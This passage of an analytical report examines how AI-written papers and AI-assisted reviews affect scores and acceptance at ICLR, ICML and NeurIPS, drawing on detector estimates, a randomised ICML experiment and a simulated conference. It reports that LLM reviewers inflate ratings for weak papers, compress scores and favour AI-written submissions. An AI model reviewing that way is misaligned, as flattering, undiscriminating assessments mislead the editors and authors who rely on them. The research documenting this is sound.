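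Authors who use AI heavily also differ from other authors. At the workshop, single-author papers had more AI text than average, as did papers from people who were first author on several submissions. The share of single-author submissions rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Someone working alone has no colleague to point out a confused argument, and someone writing several papers at once has less time for each. ICLR accepted papers with no qualified reviewer among the authors at about half the usual rate, so inexperience alone could account for some of the gap. But many of these authors might have submitted nothing without AI, and in that case AI did increase the number of weak submissions.

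Papers with a lot of AI text would probably have had an even lower acceptance rate if people had written all the reviews. Pangram flagged 17% of the workshop's reviews as fully AI-generated. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 in AI-generated reviews and 3.08 in human-written ones. To rule out differences between the papers, the chairs compared the scores of 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind. The AI-generated reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average.

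Balzer (2026) describes a similar problem in a theoretical field. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a post on a mailing list for programming-language researchers, she wrote about several submissions that she thought were almost entirely AI-generated, though she said she had no proof. They were well written and had formal rules and proof sketches, but the parts came from different contexts and made no sense together. Such a paper can take longer to reject than a badly written one, because the reviewer has to work through the formulas to find out that they are meaningless.

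Few weak AI-written papers seem to be accepted. In *Conference Report*, Klinger (2026) describes the third Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), held in October 2026, which accepted 856 of 2,939 submissions. He saw only one paper that made him wonder how it had passed review, fewer than he usually notices at language-processing conferences, though he adds that he may judge this topic less critically. One attendee's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the workshop's finding that the papers with the most AI text were mostly rejected. Weak AI-written papers may then mainly burden the people who have to read and reject them.

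### Should AI writing count against a paper?

Some researchers think reviewers should judge a paper only by its content, regardless of how the author wrote it. In the same discussion as Balzer, Fonseca (2026, *AI-generated conference submissions*) imagines a paper whose authors acknowledge that LLMs wrote the code, analysed the experiments and produced the manuscript. He asks whether reviewers should trust its claims any less. He thinks they should sometimes trust them more, because LLMs let authors produce machine-checked proofs in a reasonable time. An OpenAI model has also found a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians verified it, so rejecting it because an AI found it would have been absurd.

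The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track accept that an author can use AI responsibly, by checking every line and letting the LLM only rephrase the author's own ideas. They object that a reader can't tell whether this happened, because careful and careless authors may submit text that looks the same. The reviewer then has to do the checking that the author may have skipped. Asking authors about their AI use doesn't solve this, since NeurIPS found at least 22 position papers with half or more of their text flagged whose authors had declared that they used no AI or had declared nothing.

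Whether it matters that a paper was written with AI seems to depend mostly on how easily a reviewer can check the content. If a computer has verified a proof, or if anyone can rerun the code and get the reported numbers, the author's methods make little difference. Reviewers have to rely much more on the author's care when they assess a position paper or experiments they can't repeat. Most machine-learning papers are probably closer to the second group, because reviewers rarely have the time or computing power to rerun experiments.

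Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40% of mostly human-written papers and 15% of heavily AI-written ones deserve acceptance. At 12 hours of reviewing per paper, reviewers would spend 30 hours for each good paper in the first group and 80 hours in the second. A conference short of reviewers therefore has a reason to treat the second group differently. But if it rejected them all unread, it would lose 15 good papers in every 100 and penalize their authors for other people's poor use of AI.

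Detector scores are therefore more useful for deciding which papers to look at first than for deciding which to reject. Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, calls it bad practice to desk-reject a paper as LLM-written based only on a detector's score, and says people check every such case by hand. Puerto, in *We Need to Desk Reject More and Faster*, wants conferences to quickly reject papers that contain hallucinated references or break other rules. He argues that if authors haven't cleaned up the errors in an LLM's output, reviewers shouldn't have to do it for them. An editor can apply that rule without knowing how much of the paper an LLM wrote, though it would not catch the fluent but meaningless submissions Balzer described.

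## Does an AI-assisted review raise a paper's chance of acceptance?

An AI-assisted review probably raises a paper's chance of acceptance a little, if at all. At ICLR 2024, papers with one AI-assisted review were accepted slightly more often than similar papers with only human reviews. At ICML 2026, a randomised experiment found no difference in acceptance between papers whose reviewers were allowed to use LLMs and papers whose reviewers were not. However, the ICML experiment changed only the rules for reviewers, and many reviewers ignored them. After allowing for that, both studies are consistent with an increase of up to about two percentage points per AI-assisted review.

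### The first estimate, from ICLR 2024

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examined all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The researchers counted a review as AI-assisted if the detector GPTZero put the probability that a person wrote it below 50%. GPTZero flagged 4,887 reviews. It also flagged 1.7% of the reviews from 2018 to 2023, written before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers subtracted that share and estimated that 15.8% of the ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. They call this a lower bound because they didn't correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. With a cut-off of 5%, the share was still more than 7%.

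They then compared scores within the same paper, so that differences in paper quality couldn't distort the result. In 3,357 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and two human ones, the AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than the human reviews (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19), on a scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. The gap was largest, at 0.45 points, when another reviewer had given the paper the lowest possible score.

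The direction was the same two years later at ICLR 2026, where Emi reports that scores rose with the amount of AI in the review. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives averages of roughly 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones. Emi argues that reviewers must be handing over their judgement, because the averages would match if LLMs had only reworded reviewers' opinions. But the averages don't compare reviews of the same paper, and lenient or hurried reviewers may be the ones who use LLMs most.

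Papers with and without an AI-assisted review could differ in other ways, so Russo Latona and colleagues compared matched pairs instead of overall acceptance rates. For each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review, they looked for papers that had the same number of reviews, all human, and the same scores in all but one of them. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be paired with a paper whose three human reviews gave scores of 6, 5 and 7. Software then picked the candidate whose abstract and reviews were closest in content to those of the original paper.

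The remaining score has to stay unmatched, because that is where the AI-assisted review can make a difference. Requiring a third score of 8 as well would have removed most of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

The study matched 2,580 of 2,619 papers with partners. ICLR accepted about 37% of the papers with only human reviews and about 40% of those with one AI-assisted review. The difference was 3.1 percentage points (standard error 1.4, 95% interval about 0.3 to 5.8).

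For borderline papers, those whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points. Russo Latona and colleagues also express this as a 31.1% rise in the odds of acceptance, which sounds much larger. Odds are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection. ICLR accepted 73.6% of the borderline papers that had only human reviews, so the calculation goes:

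0.736 / 0.264 = 2.79

2.79 × 1.311 = 3.65

3.65 / (1 + 3.65) = 0.785

The chance of acceptance rises from 73.6% to about 78.5%. That is still a meaningful gain for an author.

### How solid is the 2024 estimate?

The main weakness is that reviewers decided for themselves whether to use an LLM. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. For example, someone who starts reviewing the night before the deadline may use ChatGPT and give generous scores, but would have been generous without it. To separate the effect of the LLM from differences between reviewers, a researcher would have to compare the same reviewers with and without AI, but ICLR's reviewers are anonymous.

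The matching was also fairly loose on topic. Only 19.6% of the pairs shared a keyword, compared with 1% of random pairs. Russo Latona and colleagues tested how sensitive the result was to hidden differences within pairs. For borderline papers, it could lose statistical significance if an unmeasured factor gave one paper in a pair about 7% higher odds of getting an AI-assisted review. A difference that small could easily exist, for example if some subfields have both more reviewers who use LLMs and more lenient area chairs.

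The acceptance effect also seems too large for the score effect to explain. Raising one of four scores by 0.14 raises the paper's average by 0.035 points. In the study's tables, the acceptance rate rises fastest near the borderline, by roughly 50 percentage points for each extra point in the other reviewers' average. At that rate, 0.035 points would add less than two percentage points, well below the estimated 4.9. Area chairs might find a long, fluent review more persuasive than its score alone suggests, or the AI-assisted reviewer might sway the others during the discussion. The rest could also be chance, since the interval for the 4.9 points runs from about 0.5 to 9.

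The pattern across groups of papers supports some role for chance. Russo Latona and colleagues divided the pairs into seven groups by the average of the shared scores. The effect was 4.9 points in the group from 5 to 6, 1.1 points in the group from 4 to 5, and 4.3 points in the group from 3 to 4. If a small lift mostly helps papers near the threshold, the middle group should have gained more than the one below it. (The grouping also looks unreliable at the bottom. According to the tables, ICLR accepted 21% of the papers that had only human reviews and whose shared scores averaged below 2. Such a paper could reach 3.6, the lowest average among papers accepted that year, only if its remaining reviewer gave it a 10.)

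The score difference is precisely estimated and held up under different cut-offs for the detector. But the acceptance figures are imprecise, and both results could reflect which reviewers use LLMs as much as how LLMs change reviews.

### The randomised experiment at ICML 2026

Randomisation solves the problem of who uses LLMs, because chance assigns each paper or reviewer to a group. According to Agarwal and colleagues, ICML's organisers also had a practical reason to randomise, as they planned to counteract any advantage that either of the two reviewing policies gave its papers.

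For 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers, authors insisted on the conservative policy, which banned LLMs, and ICML respected their choice. For the other 16,877, authors accepted either policy. ICML randomly moved a tenth of these papers to the conservative policy and left the rest under the permissive one, which allowed limited use. Kim and colleagues report the outcomes for both groups.

| | Moved to the conservative policy | Left under the permissive policy |
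|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of review quality (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Reviews that Pangram labelled human-written | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The acceptance rates and scores were almost identical, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. If anything, papers that ICML had moved to the conservative policy did very slightly better.

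Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Both differences are statistically clear but small. Length probably explains part of the higher rating, since the gap in rated quality fell from 0.08 to 0.04 points after Kim and colleagues adjusted for it. In an earlier NeurIPS experiment, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. LLM-assisted reviews may also include some padding. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS devoted a larger share of their text to summary and a smaller share to originality.

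ICML also randomised reviewers. Among people who were willing to review under either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLMs, it assigned 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, which allowed the same kind of within-paper comparison that Russo Latona and colleagues made, but with the policy assigned at random. The permissive group's scores were 0.002 points higher (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071), and their reviews were 199 characters longer. Area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally, though the interval for the difference in ratings is wide enough to include the 0.08 from the other comparison.

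These reviewers weren't typical of the whole committee, because people with a strong preference for either policy couldn't take part. But the result matches the comparison between papers, which covered far more reviewers.

Agarwal and colleagues call the near-zero effect on scores and decisions "quite surprising" and say they aren't sure of the reason.

### Do the two studies disagree?

The ICML experiment randomised the rule on LLM use, not the use itself. The two would be equivalent if conservative-policy reviewers never used LLMs and permissive-policy reviewers always did, but more than a fifth of the conservative-policy reviewers in Kim and colleagues' survey had used one anyway. Also, only about 60% of the reviews of permissive-policy papers came from people whose policy allowed LLMs.

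The policy did change how much reviewers used AI. Pangram labelled 63.0% of the reviews of permissive-policy papers as AI-generated or mixed, against 41.2% for the papers that ICML had moved to the conservative policy, a gap of 21.8 percentage points. The gap between the two groups of randomised reviewers was 12.8 points. ICML's hidden instructions also flagged 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, about twice the share under the conservative one. The experiment therefore compared papers that had many AI-assisted reviews with papers that had somewhat fewer, so a difference in outcomes would be only a fraction of the effect of replacing a human review with an AI-assisted one.

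The 2024 results can be scaled down in the same way to predict the effect at ICML, but first the 0.14 points must be converted to ICML's shorter scale. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates how much ICLR's first-round scores varied within and between papers in 2023 and 2025. For 2024, values halfway between the two years imply that papers' average scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. At ICML it was about 0.73, so 0.14 ICLR points correspond to roughly 0.09 ICML points.

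If an AI-assisted review scores a paper 0.09 points higher and the share of AI-assisted reviews differs by 12.8 percentage points, the average scores should differ by 0.09 × 0.128, or about 0.01. The table compares this prediction with the results. The intervals in the last two rows are calculated from the averages, standard deviations and numbers of papers that Kim and colleagues report.

| | Gap in AI-assisted reviews | Difference predicted from ICLR 2024 | Difference at ICML, permissive minus conservative | 95% interval |
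|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, randomised reviewers | 12.8 percentage points | 0.01 | 0.002 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| Scores, randomised papers | 21.8 percentage points | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.05 |
| Acceptance, randomised papers | 0.83 reviews per paper | 2.6 percentage points | −0.5 percentage points | −2.7 to 1.7 |

The score results are compatible, since the near-zero effect that surprised the organisers is what one would expect from the 2024 study. In the first row, the experiment could have detected an effect only if AI-assisted reviews scored papers more than half an ICML point higher, about six times the 2024 estimate. The second row is a more sensitive test, and the difference there is close to both the prediction and zero. Even if ICML had moved half of the eligible papers instead of a tenth, the uncertainty would have been about as large as the expected difference.

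The acceptance results fit less well with the 2024 estimate that one AI-assisted review raises acceptance by 3.1 percentage points. The share of reviews that were AI-assisted was 21.8 points higher under the permissive policy. With 3.8 reviews per paper, that is 0.83 more AI-assisted reviews per paper, so acceptance should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was half a point lower, and the upper end of the interval was a 1.7-point increase. Dividing 1.7 by 0.83 gives about two points as the largest effect per AI-assisted review consistent with that interval.

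The two results may still be consistent. The 2024 figure is also very uncertain and could be as low as 0.3. Pangram tested only a sample of reviews, so the true gap in AI use could be as small as 12 points, which would lower the prediction to about 1.5 and put it inside the interval. Still, the 3.1 points were probably too high. The effect on scores gives a smaller prediction. If ICML accepted papers strictly by average score, and the averages followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.02 would move about 0.9% of papers above the threshold, which is well inside the interval.

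These calculations assume that an AI-flagged review at ICML 2026 had the same average effect as one at ICLR 2024, even though the two studies used different detectors and LLMs had changed a great deal in between. Many of the flagged reviews in 2026 may have contained the reviewer's own opinions in an LLM's wording, which would leave the score unchanged. The calculations also assume that the rule affected scores only by changing how many reviewers used LLMs. The calculation for acceptance further assumes that two AI-assisted reviews help a paper twice as much as one.

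The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the reviewers who changed their behaviour because of the rule are typical of reviewers who use LLMs. Reviewers who stop using an LLM when told to are probably conscientious and may have used it only to fix grammar, while those who upload the paper and paste the output into the review form may do so under any policy. If so, both groups of papers received about the same number of fully AI-generated reviews, and the experiment couldn't measure their effect. The experiment is good evidence that ICML's choice between the two policies made little difference to which papers got in, but much weaker evidence that fully AI-generated reviews are harmless.

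### How many papers get an AI-generated review?

Because each paper has several reviewers, a modest share of AI-generated reviews reaches most papers. If 21% of reviews are fully AI-generated, as Pangram Labs estimated for ICLR 2026, the chance that a given review is not is 79%. A paper with four reviews then has none with probability 0.79⁴, or 39%, and at least one with probability

1 − 0.79⁴ ≈ 61%

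About 20% of papers would have two or more AI-assisted reviews. The chance of having at least one would be 51% for a paper with three reviews and 69% for a paper with five.

This assumes that AI-generated reviews are spread across papers independently of each other, which seems nearly right for 2024. GPTZero flagged 17.4% of the reviews that year, before any correction for false positives. If the flagged reviews had been spread independently, about 52% of papers would have received at least one, and 49.4% actually did.

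There is also a rough check for 2026. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) used Pangram's labels and counted 8,015 papers with at least one human-written review and at least one AI-generated review. If all of them reached a decision, they made up 58% of the 13,763 papers that did.

The Sem-Detect detector gives a much lower estimate of 5%, which reduces the chance that a paper with four reviews gets at least one such review to about 19%. That would still have been roughly 3,600 papers at ICLR 2026.

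### When places are limited

Raising one paper's chance of acceptance doesn't raise the number of papers a conference accepts. According to Russo Latona and colleagues' counts, ICLR's acceptance rate stayed between 24% and 32% from 2019 to 2024, while submissions grew almost fivefold. Organisers in effect choose a share of papers to accept, so if LLMs made every score a little higher, the threshold would rise too. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that when the number of places is fixed, each additional paper that gets in displaces another.

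AI-assisted reviews could affect many decisions while the overall acceptance rate stays the same. Suppose a conference has 20,000 submissions and 5,400 places, roughly the figures for ICLR 2026, and 60% of the papers get an AI-generated review. Suppose also that these papers are two percentage points more likely to be accepted than the others, the largest effect of one AI-assisted review that is consistent with the ICML experiment. Because the number of places is fixed, their acceptance rate rises from 27% to 27.8%, and the rate for the rest falls to 25.8%. About 100 papers gain a place, and about 100 others lose theirs. With the 3.1-point difference from ICLR 2024, about 150 papers would gain a place and as many would lose one.

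Some papers get stricter reviewers than similar papers do, for reasons unrelated to the research. Their authors can't see that this happened, and the reviews themselves may be entirely fair. The advantage would cancel out if every paper had the same number of AI-assisted reviews and they were all equally generous. The unfairness comes from the uneven distribution, since 39% of papers get no AI-generated review and 20% get two or more.

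A hundred papers is a small number next to the luck already in the system. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model to ICLR's first-round scores and simulated repeating the 2026 conference with new reviewers. Only 52% of the accepted papers got in again. On a list of 5,400 papers, that would mean about 2,600 changes. (Their simulation accepted 32% of papers instead of 27%, so the comparison is rough.)

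AI-generated reviews can also do harm without being generous. If they are less accurate than human reviews, they make decisions noisier, even if the average score and the acceptance rate stay the same. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model for 2026, two reviews of the same paper correlate at about 0.2. The average score from four such reviews has a correlation of about 0.71 with the paper's underlying quality, meaning whatever the reviewers' opinions have in common. In the extreme case where one of the four is pure noise with the same spread and the area chair counts it equally, the correlation falls to about 0.59.

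AI-generated reviews aren't pure noise, so the real loss is smaller. Baumann and colleagues tested how well the scores at ICLR 2026 predicted the final decisions on those 8,015 papers. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score from human reviewers 82% of the time and from AI-generated reviews 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison favours the human reviews, because a typical paper had about three of them and only one AI-generated review, and an average of three scores is steadier than a single score. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated, which would make those scores less predictive of decisions even if they were accurate.

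The ICML experiment can't show how much noise LLMs add, because it compared average outcomes. Kim and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of scores between the policies and found no difference, so a large change in the spread of scores is unlikely. But two lists of accepted papers can have the same length and score distribution and still contain different papers. To find out which list was better, researchers would need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same reviewers, such as a second committee's judgement of the same papers.

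## Do AI reviewers favour weak papers or papers written by AI?

Reviewers who use LLMs are more generous to weak papers than other reviewers are. This explains most of their apparent preference for papers written with an LLM, because so many of those papers are weak. Reviews written entirely by an LLM can be much more generous. In one simulated conference, LLM reviewers preferred AI-written papers to human-written ones on the same topics.

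### The apparent favouritism

Sharma and colleagues looked for favouritism in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS (2024 and 2025) and ICML (2025). They used the word-frequency method described earlier to decide which texts were LLM-assisted. Most of the analysis covers ICLR, because NeurIPS and ICML publish few rejected papers. The table gives average ICLR ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

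| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher ratings to both kinds of paper, but LLM-assisted papers gained 0.38 points more. These are averages over different papers, though. For instance, authors may use LLMs most in research areas where reviewers also happen to be lenient. Sharma and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that adjusts for research area:

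rating = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃(P × R) + area + error

P is 1 for an LLM-assisted paper and 0 for a human-written one, and R is 1 for an AI-assisted review and 0 for a human one. Replacing a human review with an AI-assisted one changes the expected rating by β₂ for a human-written paper and by β₂ + β₃ for an LLM-assisted paper, because P × R also becomes 1. The interaction term β₃ therefore measures any extra generosity towards LLM-assisted papers. The estimate is 0.38 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.53), the same as in the raw averages, so research area explains almost none of the gap.

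A regression like this compares ratings of different papers, so β₃ would be too high if the LLM-assisted papers that received an AI-assisted review were better than those that didn't. To avoid this, Sharma and colleagues took the 10,945 ICLR papers that had at least one review of each kind and compared the ratings within each paper. AI-assisted reviews rated LLM-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than the other reviews did, and human-written papers 0.244 points higher. The difference is only 0.096 points, about a quarter of the regression's estimate, and just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.058). Even if it is real, having one AI-assisted review out of four would raise an LLM-assisted paper's average rating by 0.024 points more than a human-written paper's.

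The study uses the ratings that stood after the discussion with authors, because OpenReview had overwritten the original ones. Reviewers leave most ratings unchanged, and when they change them, the ratings tend to move closer together. The gaps may therefore have been slightly larger in the original ratings.

### Leniency towards weak papers

The remaining 0.096 points could still come from paper quality, because AI-assisted reviewers might be equally lenient to all weak papers. To test this, Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper, used its rating as a rough measure of quality, and compared the AI-assisted and human ratings in the other reviews. AI-assisted ratings were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher for papers with a set-aside rating of 3 or less, and almost the same as human ratings for better papers.

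LLM-assisted papers were much more common among the weak ones. They made up 6.2% of the lowest group but 2.2% of the highest. By the study's counts, about 52% of LLM-assisted papers fell in the lowest group, compared with about 28% of human-written papers. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers give every paper in that group an extra 0.45 points and treat all other papers exactly as human reviewers do. LLM-assisted papers would then gain more on average by

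0.45 × (0.52 − 0.28) ≈ 0.11 points

which is slightly more than the difference that Sharma and colleagues found. So a reviewer with no interest in who wrote a paper could produce the whole gap. Russo Latona and colleagues also found the most generous AI-assisted scores among papers that another reviewer had rated very low, though partly from the same ICLR 2024 reviews.

When Sharma and colleagues ran the regression separately for each quality group, they did find statistically significant extra generosity of about 0.5 points towards LLM-assisted papers in the middle of the range, around ratings of 5 and 6. Those are the papers whose acceptance is most in doubt. The comparison within papers found no significant difference in any group, but it had only 131 LLM-assisted papers in the two middle groups combined, so it could easily have missed a modest preference.

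The human reviews may also explain some of the gap. In the lowest group, human reviewers rated LLM-assisted papers about one point below human-written ones, but they showed no such difference for strong papers. Perhaps the LLM-assisted papers were worse than a single rating could show. Or perhaps human reviewers lose patience with AI prose when the research is poor, and reviewers who use AI would look kind simply because they don't mind the prose.

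Among accepted papers, Sharma and colleagues found no significant extra generosity at any of the three conferences. This is weaker support than it seems, because papers need good ratings to be accepted, so looking only at accepted papers removes most of the cases where one reviewer was generous and another harsh.

Leniency makes AI-assisted reviews less useful for deciding which papers to accept. At ICLR, 77.7% of human ratings matched the final decision, compared with 73.8% of AI-assisted ones. For papers in the group rated 5, nearly 92% of the AI-assisted ratings that did not match the decision were in favour of accepting a paper that ICLR rejected.

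### When an LLM writes the whole review

In an AI-assisted review, a person may have changed or ignored the LLM's opinion. To see how an LLM reviews alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 submissions. It scored nearly every paper between 6 and 7, regardless of what human reviewers had thought. Giving strong and weak papers nearly the same score is called rating compression. An area chair learns almost nothing from such scores, and the weakest papers benefit most.

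GPT-4o's ratings were 2.25 points above the human ones for LLM-assisted papers and 1.62 points above for human-written papers. This 0.63-point difference could come from a preference for AI text, but also from compression, meaning that GPT-4o's ratings fall in a narrower range than human ones. In the ICLR data, human reviewers rated LLM-assisted papers 0.97 points lower than human-written ones. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would therefore appear to favour LLM-assisted papers by 0.97 points, which is more than GPT-4o does.

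The apparent preference was about 85% smaller in the real AI-assisted reviews. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers may lower the LLM's rating, ask it to be more critical, or use it only to write up opinions they already have.

Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, seem to do better. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, and all three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. But none reproduced the gap in human ratings between ordinary accepted papers and the few that ICLR chose for talks, and all used a narrower part of the scale than people did. *PeerCheck* (2026) instead found that LLM ratings were more spread out than human ones, but it also found that LLMs rate rejected papers too highly.

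Some LLMs are much more generous reviewers than others. Baumann and colleagues had two AI reviewers rate 60 ICLR 2026 papers. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used LLM-reworded versions of 504 papers from the same conference, half of them accepted. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) used 150 submissions to ICLR 2027.

| Study | Reviewing model | Average rating |
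|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Human reviewers | 4.3 |
| | GPT | 7.3 |
| | Claude | 6.1 |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 3.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.5 |
| | Qwen3 VL | 8.0 |
| Leysen and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 |

The studies used different papers and review forms, so their averages are only roughly comparable. But within the Leysen study, all models saw the same papers and form, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's average rating was more than four points above Claude Haiku 5.5's. Flash rated 96% of the papers at least a weak accept, and Haiku only 7%. If reviewers copied their ratings from a chatbot, the choice of chatbot could decide a paper's outcome. The wording of reviews also varies by model. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 ICLR reviews by a Llama model contained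 phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

First-round ratings at ICLR have become less spread out overall. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the variance between papers fell from 0.73 in 2023 to 0.49 in 2025, while the share of ratings of 8 or 10 fell from 12.4% to 8.0%. AI-assisted reviewing grew over the same years, and LLMs giving a narrower range of ratings would have this effect, but so would more cautious human reviewers or a growing number of middling submissions. The estimates can't separate these causes.

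### Meta-reviews

Sharma and colleagues classified up to 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews as LLM-assisted. They then asked whether papers with these meta-reviews were more likely to be accepted than other papers with the same average rating, level of reviewer disagreement and research area.

It was. The odds of acceptance were about 24% higher, which would take a paper with an even chance to about 55%. Raising the paper's average rating by 0.06 points would have had the same effect. (The published 95% interval is implausibly narrow. With the 19,076 papers submitted in those two years, a standard calculation would give an interval at least five times as wide, though the effect would probably still be above zero.)

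This doesn't show that LLMs persuade area chairs to accept papers. Acceptances are easier to write up because they mostly summarise favourable reviews, so area chairs may use an LLM for acceptances and write the rejections themselves. Lenient area chairs may also be more likely to use LLMs.

GPT-4o was much harsher when it made the decision alone. Sharma and colleagues gave it the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked for a meta-review with a decision. It accepted 44 papers (19.1%), whereas the area chairs had accepted 107 (46.5%), including all 44 of those. GPT-4o therefore recognised the clear cases and turned down most borderline papers. Its decisions matched the real ones for 72.6% of the papers, while rejecting every paper would have matched 53.5%.

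The same model is generous as a reviewer and harsh as an area chair, which seems odd. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it takes the labels on the rating scale literally. ICLR's form calls an 8 "accept", but reviewers treat an 8 as a very good score, and many accepted papers average below 8. A model that takes the labels literally will give high ratings to papers it would accept, and then treat human ratings of 6 as too low for acceptance. In any case, area chairs who used LLMs accepted more papers than those who didn't, so they can't simply have been copying decisions like GPT-4o's.

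### A simulated conference

In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues had LLMs both write and review papers. They chose 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics, then had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. The models searched the literature, proposed an idea, designed experiments and wrote the paper in ICLR's format. They predicted the results instead of running the experiments, and Li and colleagues limited each claimed improvement to the size of the one in the matching human paper.

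An LLM then played three reviewers, the authors responding to them, and the area chair. The simulated conference accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. In an earlier test on 100 real submissions, half of which ICLR had accepted, this procedure got 66% to 80% of the decisions right, depending on the model.

| Reviewing model | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Accepted, human papers | Accepted, AI papers |
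|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three models scored the AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher and accepted them at rates 9 to 24 percentage points higher. Gemini had the 24-point difference in acceptance rates with a score gap of only 0.14 points. This is presumably because most scores lay close to the threshold, where a slight preference can change many decisions.

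Li and colleagues checked the result with 13 people who had graduate training in computer science and didn't know who had written which paper. Two of them judged each of the 15 pairs in which the LLM reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI-written paper. They chose the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI-written one in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties. That difference could easily happen by chance if people had no preference. The check is fairly good evidence that people don't share the LLMs' strong preference in these cases. It is weak evidence about the other 85 pairs, because the largest gaps in noisy scores are also the most likely to be mistakes.

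### How far do the two studies agree?

Both studies found that LLMs rate AI-written papers more favourably than people do, but they differ on whether LLMs prefer them to human-written papers. In the real ICLR data, AI-assisted reviews still scored LLM-assisted papers 0.59 points lower than human-written ones. Leniency towards weak papers can shrink that gap but can't reverse it, since a lenient reviewer has no reason to score a weak paper above a better one. If the AI-written papers in the simulation were no better than the human-written ones, something other than leniency must have led the LLM reviewers to prefer them.

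One possible explanation is that the simulated papers' results were invented. Real experiments produce awkward numbers that need explaining, which a model making up its results can leave out even when the headline improvement is capped. Another difference is that no person made any of the simulated reviewers' judgements. A model also wrote the simulated papers from start to finish, whereas the LLM-assisted papers at ICLR had human authors, many of whom had probably used an LLM for only part of the text.

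A preference for the models' own prose seems less likely to be the main cause. DeepSeek models wrote the papers, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured them by only 0.17 points, compared with 0.33 for GPT-5.5.

Tone may matter more, as LLM reviewers seem to mark down papers that dwell on problems. Li and colleagues compared papers on topics such as model failures, bias and security with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human scores. The LLM reviewers scored the papers about problems 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Some of these papers stayed below the threshold through five rounds of revision, although ICLR had accepted several of them. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had an LLM reword papers in a more cautious tone without changing the science, and all six models they tested scored the cautious versions below the originals. A more confident tone significantly raised scores from only two of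 the six, so the main effect was a penalty for caution. Whether the English sounded native made little difference. AI-written abstracts in the simulation kept a positive tone even when they discussed problems, which may have spared them the penalty.

LLM reviewers don't favour AI authorship when a paper declares it. Leysen and colleagues changed only the section in which ICLR 2027 authors state how they used AI, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Declaring help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings of any reviewer. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step, three of the six gave significantly lower ratings. All six did so when it said that AI had done everything, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points. (That last statement was also the only one in which the authors didn't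 take responsibility for the paper, which may explain part of the drop.)

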